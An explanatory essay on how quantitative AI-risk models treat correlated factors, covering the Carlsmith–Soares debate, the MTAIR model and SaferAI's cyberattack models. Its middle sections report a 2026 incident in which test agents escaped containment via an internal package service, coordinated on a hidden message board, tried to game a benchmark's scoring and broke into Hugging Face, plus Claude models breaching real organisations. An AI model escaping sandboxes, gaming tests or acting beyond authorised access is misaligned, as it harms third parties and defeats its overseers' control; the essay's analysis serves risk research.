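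Learning that one premise is true can make another more likely even if the two have no causal connection. This happens when one theory predicts both premises and the other theories predict neither, because confirming the first premise makes that theory more credible. A forecaster's conditional probabilities should include that update.

To see how much it can matter, imagine a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that Soares's three numbers are right and a 90% chance that Carlsmith's are:

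| | Carlsmith | Soares | Simple average, weighted 90 to 10 | Updated after each premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems arrive | 65% | 85% | 67% | 67% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 41% | 43% |
| They disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 27.5% | 41% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 7.6% | 11.8% |

The last column is correct for this reader. Once the first two premises have come true, the reader should give Soares's numbers a weight of 28% instead of 10%, because they assigned those premises higher probabilities. Averaging each premise separately leaves out this change in weight and understates the risk by about a third.

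### Correlations among the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Their overall estimates varied widely, and a few reviewers were unwilling to use the six premises at all. In 2023 a writer on LessWrong checked whether reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise also gave high probabilities for the others. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises, 13 were positive.

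If the sign of each correlation were a separate coin toss, 13 or more of the 15 would be positive about 0.4% of the time. The writer warned readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The coin-toss calculation doesn't apply because the correlations all come from the same few people and so aren't independent. The writer had also left out one anonymous reviewer. Soares had answered only three questions, so the writer split two of his answers evenly across the remaining premises, which builds in some agreement between those premises. The writer asked whether the result would have appeared in the post if it had pointed the other way.

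Even with better data, this test would not directly measure the fallacy, because the correlations describe differences between people and the fallacy is a mistake within one person's reasoning. A reviewer could condition each premise correctly on the earlier ones and still give higher numbers than a colleague for all six, because their views of AI differ.

The finding fits the writer's explanation that broad habits of thought affect several answers at once. Someone who expects sudden jumps in technology may think both that AI is hard to make safe and that it could take over quickly. Someone who thinks incentives are powerful may expect companies to build risky systems and to deploy them carelessly. If an early premise unexpectedly proves true, such a person would have to revise the habit as well as the single answer, which people find difficult.

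The writer was about 75% confident that multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives estimates that are systematically too low, but had not seen good evidence of this in practice. A proper test would need many forecasts, some broken into stages and some not, of similar events with known outcomes, and there are no such outcomes for AI catastrophe.

### In defence of multiplying

Defenders of the method point out that the chain rule is a theorem. If the product is too low, at least one of the conditional probabilities is too low and should be corrected. Carlsmith listed the main dangers himself, including that it is hard to imagine earlier premises having come true and that a longer list of premises may produce a lower estimate. He also pointed out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

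Some claims require many separate things to happen, and anyone who judges such a claim without breaking it up might overlook how many. Carlsmith's reply to Soares gives the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Carlsmith wanted premises that reflect all of a claim's separate requirements, and no more. He thought the AI argument had at least two and probably three, which are that powerful AI arrives, that making it safe is a real problem, and that humanity fails to solve it.

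Conditioning properly is hard even for people who know the rule. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, includes notes from a workshop on Carlsmith's premises. Participants observed that very different worlds are possible even if the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, is true. In some, a careful developer already has a safe system and uses it for defence. In others, there have been alarming accidents and a strong response, and in still others, a dangerous system appears with no warning. The probability of the fourth premise has to be an average over these worlds, weighted by how likely each is given the third premise.

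### Other routes to catastrophe

The charge of neglecting other routes is easier to state exactly. For any list of premises,

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe with all premises true) + P(catastrophe with at least one false)

and a product like Carlsmith's covers only the first term. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Developers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident.

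Carlsmith told Soares that he did not think the second term, the risk from scenarios that avoid some of the premises, made up anywhere near half of the total. Almost any scenario in which AI disempowers humanity includes the later premises. If the omitted scenarios did account for half of the risk, the total would be twice the product, or about 10%. They could therefore explain the gap between 5% and 77% on their own only if they made up nearly all of the risk.

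Arguments from many routes have a matching weakness. Suppose that someone lists ten ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the true chance of each is only 2%, the answer should have been 18%. People who avoid extreme probabilities overstate small chances as readily as they understate large ones, and a longer list then pushes the total up instead of down.

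A shared condition can make a long chain of steps more likely to succeed, but it also means that a long list of alternative routes adds less to the total risk. The Fréchet bounds for the probability of at least one of several events run from the largest single probability to the sum of them all, capped at 100%. For the ten routes, the range is 10% to 100%. If one condition, such as AI being hard to control, opens all ten routes or none of them, the risk is just 10%.

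### Which outcome needs everything to go right?

In a conjunctive model, an outcome requires every condition on a list, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough. Carlsmith models catastrophe as conjunctive, which makes survival disjunctive, since humanity escapes if any premise fails.

Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. In the MTAIR article's summary of his argument, many organisations are trying to build human-level AI, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. To prevent this, someone has to build a safe system and then quickly use it to end the danger from all the others. If humanity needs several such things to go right, general uncertainty about the future makes disaster more likely.

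Soares illustrates the reversal with three requirements for humanity to survive to 2070: it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stresses that these are not his own numbers. The same cautious style of guessing can produce a low chance of catastrophe or a low chance of survival, depending on which outcome's requirements are listed.

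Carlsmith had tried to guard against effects of wording by restating his premises positively, as ways in which things turn out well. He then estimated a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that the new list was just the original inverted. Survival still required only one of the original premises to fail, so the exercise could not show whether survival itself has many requirements.

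Carlsmith answered that the three requirements are not all strictly necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with mediocre researchers if the problem is easy enough. If it survives in 30% of the worlds where at least one requirement is not met, its chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 46%.

Soares's example has the same gap he found in Carlsmith's report. Each product is only a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. Someone who accepted both lists of numbers would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more and the chance of survival at 22.5% or more. These bounds are compatible, and they leave the risk of catastrophe anywhere between 5% and 77.5%. Narrowing that range requires estimating what happens in the scenarios that fit neither list.

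### How the 2023 model treats the links

The MTAIR researchers turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model in which users can enter their own probabilities or choose the reviewers'. The median of the reviewers' totals was about 9%. As in the original report, the probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so the model allows one event to affect the next.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also treats each of the six probabilities as uncertain, with a spread fitted to the reviewers' disagreement. At this second level the links disappear. The model draws the six probabilities independently, as Bates did with the survey answers. The researchers give the formula that shows what this leaves out:

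E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E means the average, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when x and y tend to be high together. In the example of the careless and alert defenders, x and y are the chances that the first and second steps succeed. Both are 0.9 against the careless defender and 0.1 against the alert one. Each averages 0.5 and their covariance is 0.16, so the chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 41%. Without the covariance it would be 25%.

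The MTAIR researchers acknowledge that the covariances between the premises are probably not zero and that their model cannot represent them. If the covariances are all positive, the model's average is too low, for the same reason that averaging Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates premise by premise gave 7.6% instead of 11.8%.

In their model, one apparent effect of uncertainty comes from the framing. When they widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved, as in Bates's simulation. If the model had instead listed six problems that humanity must solve to survive, more uncertainty would have raised the median risk. They conclude that neither shift is a reason to think the world is safer or more dangerous.

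Which framing fits better depends on what would happen by default. If the world is heading for disaster unless someone carries out a specific rescue, survival depends on several things all going right. If there are many ways to respond, including clumsy and unplanned ones, treating all of those things as necessary is too strict. The MTAIR researchers recommend being uncertain about the framing and comparing models of both kinds, although their own model includes only Carlsmith's framing. The workshop participants thought his version leaned towards optimism, but that simply switching to the opposite framing would be no better.

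In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested finding any factor that affects several premises at once and making it a premise too. In the five-step example, the analyst would first estimate the probability that the defenders are careless, then estimate every step separately for careless and careful defenders. This gives the right joint probability but requires more estimates: 13 instead of six for six premises and one yes-or-no condition. Three such conditions produce eight combinations and require 55 estimates.

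## Why do the factors in AI risk scenarios interact?

Each shared condition added to a risk model requires more estimates, so an analyst has to decide which conditions are worth including. Five mechanisms are likely to link the factors in an AI scenario. A capable AI model can improve many steps at once, one unsolved step can hold back all the others, attackers and defenders respond to each other, safeguards can share a weakness, and AI systems can pool what they discover. Little quantitative data exists on any of these mechanisms. Some of the best evidence comes from security breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

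### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses software tools to carry out a task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but some of them got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

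METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on the test and hoped to find clues there about how it was scored. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

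OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, but the record is detailed, with about 1,300 transcripts available to METR. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model was often unreliable at the analysis and was one of the two involved in the attack, so METR's counts are approximate.

### One model improves many steps

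The steps of a cyberattack require overlapping skills, so a model that gets better at coding and planning will help at nearly every step of a ransomware attack. Touzet and colleagues point out that a score on a single benchmark also probably reflects several capabilities. If an analyst uses one score to estimate several steps, and that score overstates how much the model would help a real attacker, all of those estimates will be too high.

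Suppose that an upcoming model is equally likely to give attackers no help or to double their chance of success at each of four steps. The risk then either stays the same or rises to 16 times its current level, for an average of 8.5 times. Multiplying the average uplift of 1.5 across the four steps gives only 5.1 times, because that calculation leaves out the fact that the model helps with every step or with none.

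Defenders can use the same model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI companies, notes that the ability to find a flaw in software helps an attacker exploit it and a defender patch it. If defenders use the model to cut each of the four doubled chances by a third, the risk rises to 3.2 times its original level instead of 16 times. If they cut each by more than half, the risk falls below its original level. Small differences in how much each side benefits at each step compound, as the uplift does.

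The agents that attacked Hugging Face found new flaws, wrote code to exploit them, gained administrator rights and moved between machines, so the same models carried out most of the steps in a long attack. OpenAI also reviewed the training of the internal research model behind most of the attack and found that, as training went on, agents more often cheated, probed systems outside their tasks and shared data with other agents without permission. OpenAI attributes this to some training tasks that rewarded agents for getting around obstacles.

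At least three factors in this scenario rose together in one model, which supports the idea of a common cause. But these factors are tendencies to misbehave rather than skills, and the evidence comes from a few training runs at one company. An analyst can't determine from it what correlation to assume between the steps of a different attack.

### Bottlenecks

Help with one step of an attack may make very little difference until someone also solves the hardest remaining step. In a hypothetical four-step attack, a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of three steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the fourth, and novices make 100 attempts a year.

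| What AI helps with | Chance at each easier step | Chance at the hardest step | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.1% | One in 80 years |
| The three easier steps | 90% | 0.1% | One in 14 years |
| The hardest step | 50% | 50% | 6 a year |
| All four steps | 90% | 50% | 36 a year |

If AI helps only with the three easier steps, it adds about 0.06 successes a year. If it also helps with the hardest step, the same help with the easier steps adds 30 a year. The two kinds of help interact only when their effect is measured as a difference rather than a ratio, because help with the easier steps multiplies the number of successes by 5.8 in both cases. If the hardest step is impossible without AI, help with only the easier steps adds nothing.

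Bottlenecks can therefore keep the risk low for a long time before it jumps. Suppose that models learn the easier steps first. The average chance of success over the four steps would rise from 38% to 68%, and then to 80% when a later model helps with the hardest step. That last improvement makes successful attacks 500 times as frequent, but an evaluator who tracks the average would think progress had slowed, because the average rose by 12 points instead of 30.

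The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for the steps that most obstruct attackers and to focus on stopping their models from helping with those steps. It warns that a bottleneck can occur at any stage of an attack. Nearly every company in its survey of safety frameworks treats the discovery of previously unknown flaws (zero-days) as a major warning level. The Forum's advice is sensible, but it draws on discussions among member companies rather than on measurements of how much each step hinders attackers.

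The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern. METR found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on the company's servers, and that participation then quickly rose to over 90%. The group gained high-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after an agent first ran its own commands on the servers.

Another of the agents' projects stalled at one step. The agents wanted to replace the software they had to attack with copies that were easier to attack. They built working copies for many of the tasks, but the copies were useless unless the test used them, and METR never saw the agents make that happen.

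### Attackers and defenders adapt

Profitable attacks attract more criminals, which is how the risk tripled in the earlier ransomware example. Mounting losses also lead defenders to spend more on security. If the defenders in that example then halve each attack's chance of success, the risk falls to 1.5 times its original level. But if criminals respond within weeks and companies take years, most of the harm will come before the defences improve.

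Defenders can respond only to losses they notice. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests, in some cases as early as April. When Anthropic tried to contact them in late July, it could reach only two, and neither had detected the activity. OpenAI's disclosure therefore prompted a defensive response at Anthropic, while the victims had seen no reason to change anything.

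Attackers can also switch methods when defenders close off a route, which weakens the effect of each fix. On 5 July, before the attack, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about two days, agents found a new way to exchange messages and a different flaw that led to the internet. Counting all the risk from the old route as removed would have greatly overstated the benefit of the repairs, because the agents still had the same goal and skills.

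OpenAI expects criminals to copy this kind of coordinated attack and improve on it, and it urges organisations to use more AI in their defences. Evaluations of a model's capabilities can't test whether attackers and defenders will behave this way. Touzet and colleagues criticise estimates based on such evaluations for often leaving out attackers' behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies have yet to settle how to treat a model that gives a little help to many novices. Even if each novice does little damage alone, together they could overwhelm defenders.

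Without evidence on how fast and how strongly each side responds, an analyst can't say whether adaptation will raise or lower the risk overall.

### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Developers often rely on defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the last nine safeguards add no protection.

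An attacker must get past every safeguard, and each is unlikely to fail, so even a slight shared weakness can make an estimate that assumes independence far too low. Suppose that a condition with a 1% chance of occurring disables all ten safeguards, and that they otherwise fail independently about 9% of the time, which keeps the overall failure rate of each at 10%. All ten then fail together about 1% of the time, or 100 million times as often as under independence. Yet the correlation between any two of them is only 0.09, which a modest set of tests could easily miss.

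Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that 1%, even if the safeguard were otherwise excellent. Adding one that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the 1% to 0.5%. For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer methods that fail in different circumstances over methods that fail less often.

Dung and Mai examined whether different safeguards share weaknesses by checking seven methods of training or designing AI systems to behave safely against seven general conditions under which such methods might fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers refusing to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less capable product. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though to varying degrees. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives reasons to expect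 correlated failures but does not estimate failure rates. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which work differently from training and might share fewer of its weaknesses.

In the Hugging Face attack, two barriers failed through the same service. OpenAI ran an internal software store so that agents could install packages without contacting the public internet. Agents misused the store to reach the internet and to message one another. An analyst who had multiplied the chance of a leak to the internet by the chance of contact between agents would have underestimated the chance of both happening.

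OpenAI had also switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous cyber requests, to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic did the same in its tests. Running such a test removes several safeguards at once, so safety then depends almost entirely on keeping the agents contained.

OpenAI later tested some of the missing protections. According to the company's preliminary results, the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could cut the agents' tendency to compromise systems more than 100-fold, and a second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Multiplying the two effects to estimate their combined effect would assume that the protections fail independently, but both depend on how OpenAI's models judge a situation.

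OpenAI's staff were another safeguard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Even after the discovery on 5 July, the leaders responsible for such incidents did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. If OpenAI's staff did not expect agents to coordinate, that one mistaken assumption could have weakened both the technical barriers and the response to the alarms.

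### Many agents acting together

When agents share their discoveries, only one of them has to solve each hard step. Imagine an attack with three hard steps, where any one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each. An agent working alone completes all three one time in a billion. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes the attack is still only about 1 in 830,000. If they share every solution, the chance that the group solves any given step is

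1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and the chance that it solves all three is 0.7³, or about 34%.

This calculation assumes that each agent's attempt is independent, so it overstates the benefit of using many agents when they are copies of one model. If a step is beyond that model, 1,200 copies may be no better than one. More agents help most when success depends on luck or on trying many different ideas.

On the message board, work passed from one agent to another. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the rest. It later worked out how to read files on the servers, and a different agent was the first to run commands there. Others assigned work. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances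 on the test but gave the others useful information, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do.

How much coordination increased the harm is much less clear. METR could not determine how much of it helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and they never found a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied. METR also worried that the AI models it used as analysts might have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

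The agents shared their mistakes as well as their discoveries. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task on the test. An agent could have passed by submitting that answer, because OpenAI had never switched on a check of how answers were obtained. But the agents concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scoring would include such a check, and they attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool it. The false belief spread through the group, and hundreds of agents acted on it.

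### Conditions that were present together

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The wider attack also required technical weaknesses at both companies. Anthropic's breaches involved a different mixture:

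| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | An unknown flaw in an internal service | Left open by mistake |
| Task | Often impossible as set | No limits on where to search |
| Usual product safeguards | Reduced or off | Off |
| Weakness at the victims | Exposed credentials and unknown flaws | Mostly basic flaws, such as weak passwords |
| Contact between agents | About 1,200 on one message board | No part in the account |

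Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left internet access open. Claude came across real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. The incident combined a capable model, a false instruction, a misconfigured network and missing safeguards.

These conditions were rarer at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found breaches in six. Four of the six came from a single exercise in which the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, so the breaches were not all independent. At OpenAI, much of the supposedly unexpected combination had been in place for weeks. Agents started leaving each other messages in May, had reached the internet through the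 same internal service by 26 May, and gained administrator access to it on 26 June.

OpenAI's data gives some idea of how much the impossible tasks mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. But all the agents could reach the board, so the comparison can't show what impossible tasks would have led to without it.

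The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but reasoned that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Newer models may well behave better, but the three were given different exercises, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

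Anthropic describes its breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says that Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly set out which systems were in scope, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. If both claims are right, either clearer instructions or the safeguards would probably have prevented the harm on their own. Since either could be credited with nearly all of the prevention, it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

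To measure how these conditions interact, an analyst would need the rate of harm under every combination of them. If each of the table's five rows is treated as a yes-or-no condition, there are 32 combinations. A breach shows that harm can happen under one combination, but not how often it would happen under the other 31.

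## How do existing quantitative models of AI risk handle interactions?

Nobody knows how often harm occurs under each of those 32 combinations of conditions, so anyone building a risk model has to choose which links to include and guess how strong they are. SaferAI made one of the first systematic attempts to do this for AI, with nine models of cyberattacks. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include the ransomware scenario described earlier.

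All nine models multiply the same four factors as the ransomware example: attackers, attempts, chance of success and harm per success. The steps of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 aims, such as gaining access or moving between machines. Murray and colleagues treat an aim as a step if failing at it would end the attack.

### From benchmark scores to yearly harm

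To estimate what AI changes, the researchers tie each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. They then asked what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. They report results for a system that matches the best scores as of October 2025 and for a future system that solves even the hardest tasks.

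Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds.

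To save effort, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. These include four of the nine ransomware steps. Even if AI made all four certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise only by a factor of 1.7, so leaving them out can't cause a large underestimate of AI's effect.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the experts' answers. It draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

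### Links that the models include

Experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step succeeded, but the chain rule requires the chance given that all earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent here because an attack fails if any step fails. That is true if attackers can't reach a step without completing every step before it. But the researchers also say that their steps need not follow the order of a real attack, and in that case considering only the previous step can lose information.

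In the earlier example of careless and alert defenders, each step has an 82% chance of success given that the one before it succeeded. Using only that figure for the last four steps gives

0.5 × 0.82⁴ ≈ 23%

for all five steps. The correct answer is 30%, and assuming independence gives 3.1%. Conditioning on one earlier step therefore captures most of the dependence in this case.

The benchmark score is a second link between factors. It is a common cause, because a higher score changes many of them at once. If analysts are unsure how capable an AI system is, they can enter a range of scores, and the factors will then rise and fall together in the simulation. But each published result uses a single fixed score, which removes this source of correlation.

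SaferAI's simulation also draws every factor from one expert at a time, which preserves links between the factors. Bates's simulation of survey answers mixed different people's numbers, which weakened any link between the factors. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes none of the four factors and another thinks it triples all four. Their totals are 1 and 81 times the baseline, for an average of 41. Averaging each factor across the two experts first gives 2 for each factor, and multiplying those averages gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times the baseline.

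However, the simulation draws the factors independently within each expert's answers. If four factors each have an error factor of 3, their product has an error factor of 9 when the errors are independent and 32 when their pairwise correlation is 0.5. An expert who misjudges how much a benchmark score matters in practice will probably make that mistake for several factors, so the simulated ranges are likely too narrow.

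### Links that they leave out

A successful crew may attract imitators, but the model has no arrow from the chance of success to the number of attackers. Experts could allow for imitation when they estimate how many attackers a given AI system would attract. But if the simulation samples an unusually high chance of success, the number of attackers does not change in response.

In the model, each step either succeeds or fails. A real intruder might get in but leave traces that make later detection more likely. Attackers may also use the same method several times, for example to move through a series of machines, and the first success makes the next one easier. The experts have to account for all of this in a single probability for the step.

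When either of two methods is enough to complete a step, the models assume that the methods succeed or fail independently. If each works half the time, this assumption implies that at least one works 75% of the time. But if both rely on the same unpatched flaw, the figure could be as low as 50%. In this case, assuming independence overstates the risk.

The models also hold defences fixed. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, since determined users can currently get around most safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out growth in the number of attackers lowers them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

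Some interactions occur between scenarios. One of the nine models covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them, often to ransomware groups. More thefts should make the ransomware attacks in another model more likely to succeed, but the two models are not connected. Murray and colleagues suggest joining such models in future.

### Which factor accounts for the increase?

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the late-2025 level raised the expected harm. Murray and colleagues divide the changes in expected harm among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The analyst starts with every factor at its baseline, then switches them one at a time to their values with AI and records how much each switch changes the result. A factor's Shapley value is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

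Take a baseline risk of 1 and two factors, one that AI doubles and one that it multiplies by five:

| | Added if switched first | Added if switched second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled factor, in units of risk | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Fivefold factor, in units of risk | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Doubled factor, in logs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fivefold factor, in logs | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In units of risk, each factor contributes 4 more when added second than when added first. That extra 4 is the interaction, and the Shapley values split it evenly between the two factors. On a log scale, each factor contributes the same amount in either order.

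SaferAI calculates Shapley values on the logarithm of risk. As Murray and colleagues point out, each factor's Shapley value is then the logarithm of its own ratio. They regard this simplicity as an advantage, but it means that the results cannot show any interaction in a model that only multiplies its factors. Calculating the values in units of risk would show only the interaction that multiplication creates. If more successful attacks attract more criminals, neither version could show this effect, because the model does not link the two.

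The attribution also uses the average value of each factor, so it omits the correlation between factors created by sampling one expert at a time. For the two experts above, it would divide a 16-fold increase among the factors, although the increase in the simulation is 41-fold.

No single factor drove the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of arrest and the limits of attackers' infrastructure. Other factors mattered a great deal in some scenarios and hardly at all in others.

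In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected harm fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

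(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

For example, a best guess of 10 has a mean of 13.5 with limits of 1 and 40, but a mean of 10 with limits of 5 and 15. If the limits on three factors narrowed this way, the estimated risk would fall by about 60% with no change in the best guesses. Part of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios may therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

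### Borgonovo's index

A separate question is which factor contributes most to the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues use an index named after Emanuele Borgonovo, who also worked on the problem of taking logs in sensitivity analysis. It measures how far the distribution of the total risk moves when the analyst learns one factor's exact value. If f(y) is the distribution before and f(y | x) is the distribution after, the index is

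δ = ½ × average over x of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy

It is 0 if learning the factor changes nothing, and it approaches 1 if learning the factor nearly settles the answer.

In the earlier example, two factors are each set to 1 or 3, each by its own coin toss. Their product has a 25% chance of being 1, a 50% chance of being 3 and a 25% chance of being 9. If the first factor is 1, the product is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and never 9. The three probabilities have then changed by 25, 0 and 25 percentage points, and half the total is 25 points. The change is just as large if the first factor is 3, so the index is 0.25.

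Taking the log of the product relabels the three outcomes without changing their probabilities, so the index stays at 0.25. The index therefore avoids the problem with Sobol's decomposition, where the shares depend on the scale.

SaferAI used this index to conclude that its four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty, since the index was too low for any one factor to explain the uncertainty alone. This does not show that interactions cause the uncertainty, because four independent and equally uncertain factors would produce the same pattern. Correlations between the experts' answers can also make the indices more alike. When the simulation draws all four factors from the same expert, knowing one factor's value helps identify the expert and therefore predict the other three.

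### Human and simulated experts

For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, SaferAI compared estimates from human experts with those from simulated experts. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were sometimes as much as 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times smaller. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of AI's effect on total risk was at times more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

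Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. But eight of the nine models rely on the simulated experts, whose estimates are cautious for three of the four factors but not for the chance of success. The Shapley results for those scenarios may therefore overstate how much the chance of success contributes.

The human experts also disagreed more about quantities when the assumed AI was more capable, and their combined distribution had a heavier tail of very high losses. That makes sense, because they had seen what current systems could do but had to imagine what more capable ones could do. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern of this kind, so their ranges may be least reliable for the most capable systems.

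The human experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. One would expect experts to give wider ranges when their answers are far from the group's average, but the correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

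SaferAI's researchers also looked at which steps stop the most attacks. They took the logarithm of each step's chance of success and divided it by the sum of the logarithms for all the steps. In the baseline ransomware chain, for example, running code on the victim's machine has a 50% chance and accounts for

log 0.5 / log 0.064 ≈ 25%

of the total difficulty. According to their results, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines when attackers have no AI, but the order reverses with late-2025 AI. Breaking in is the second-biggest obstacle in both cases and becomes less important once AI can solve every benchmark task. The reversal should not carry much weight. In the earlier table of best guesses, spreading was already slightly harder than gaining administrator rights, with a 65% chance against 70%.

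AI has the most room to raise the chance of success at difficult steps. For example, it can at most double a 50% chance, and it can raise a 90% chance by no more than a ninth. However, in a multiplicative model, halving the chance of success at any step halves the risk, so defenders should look for the step that is easiest to defend, which may not be the main bottleneck.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

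In a 2026 online exchange with SaferAI's researchers, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger questioned whether breaking a risk into factors improves the estimate. He suggested instead describing an AI system to experts and asking them how much damage it will cause each year. He guessed that this would be more accurate, especially when the experts know more about the system than just its benchmark scores.

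His main concern was feedback. The number of attacks might rise sharply if one proved very profitable, and heavy losses might lead companies to improve their defences. An expert who estimates the total directly can account for both effects, but multiplying separate estimates of attackers, attempts and success rates leaves them out unless someone builds them into the model.

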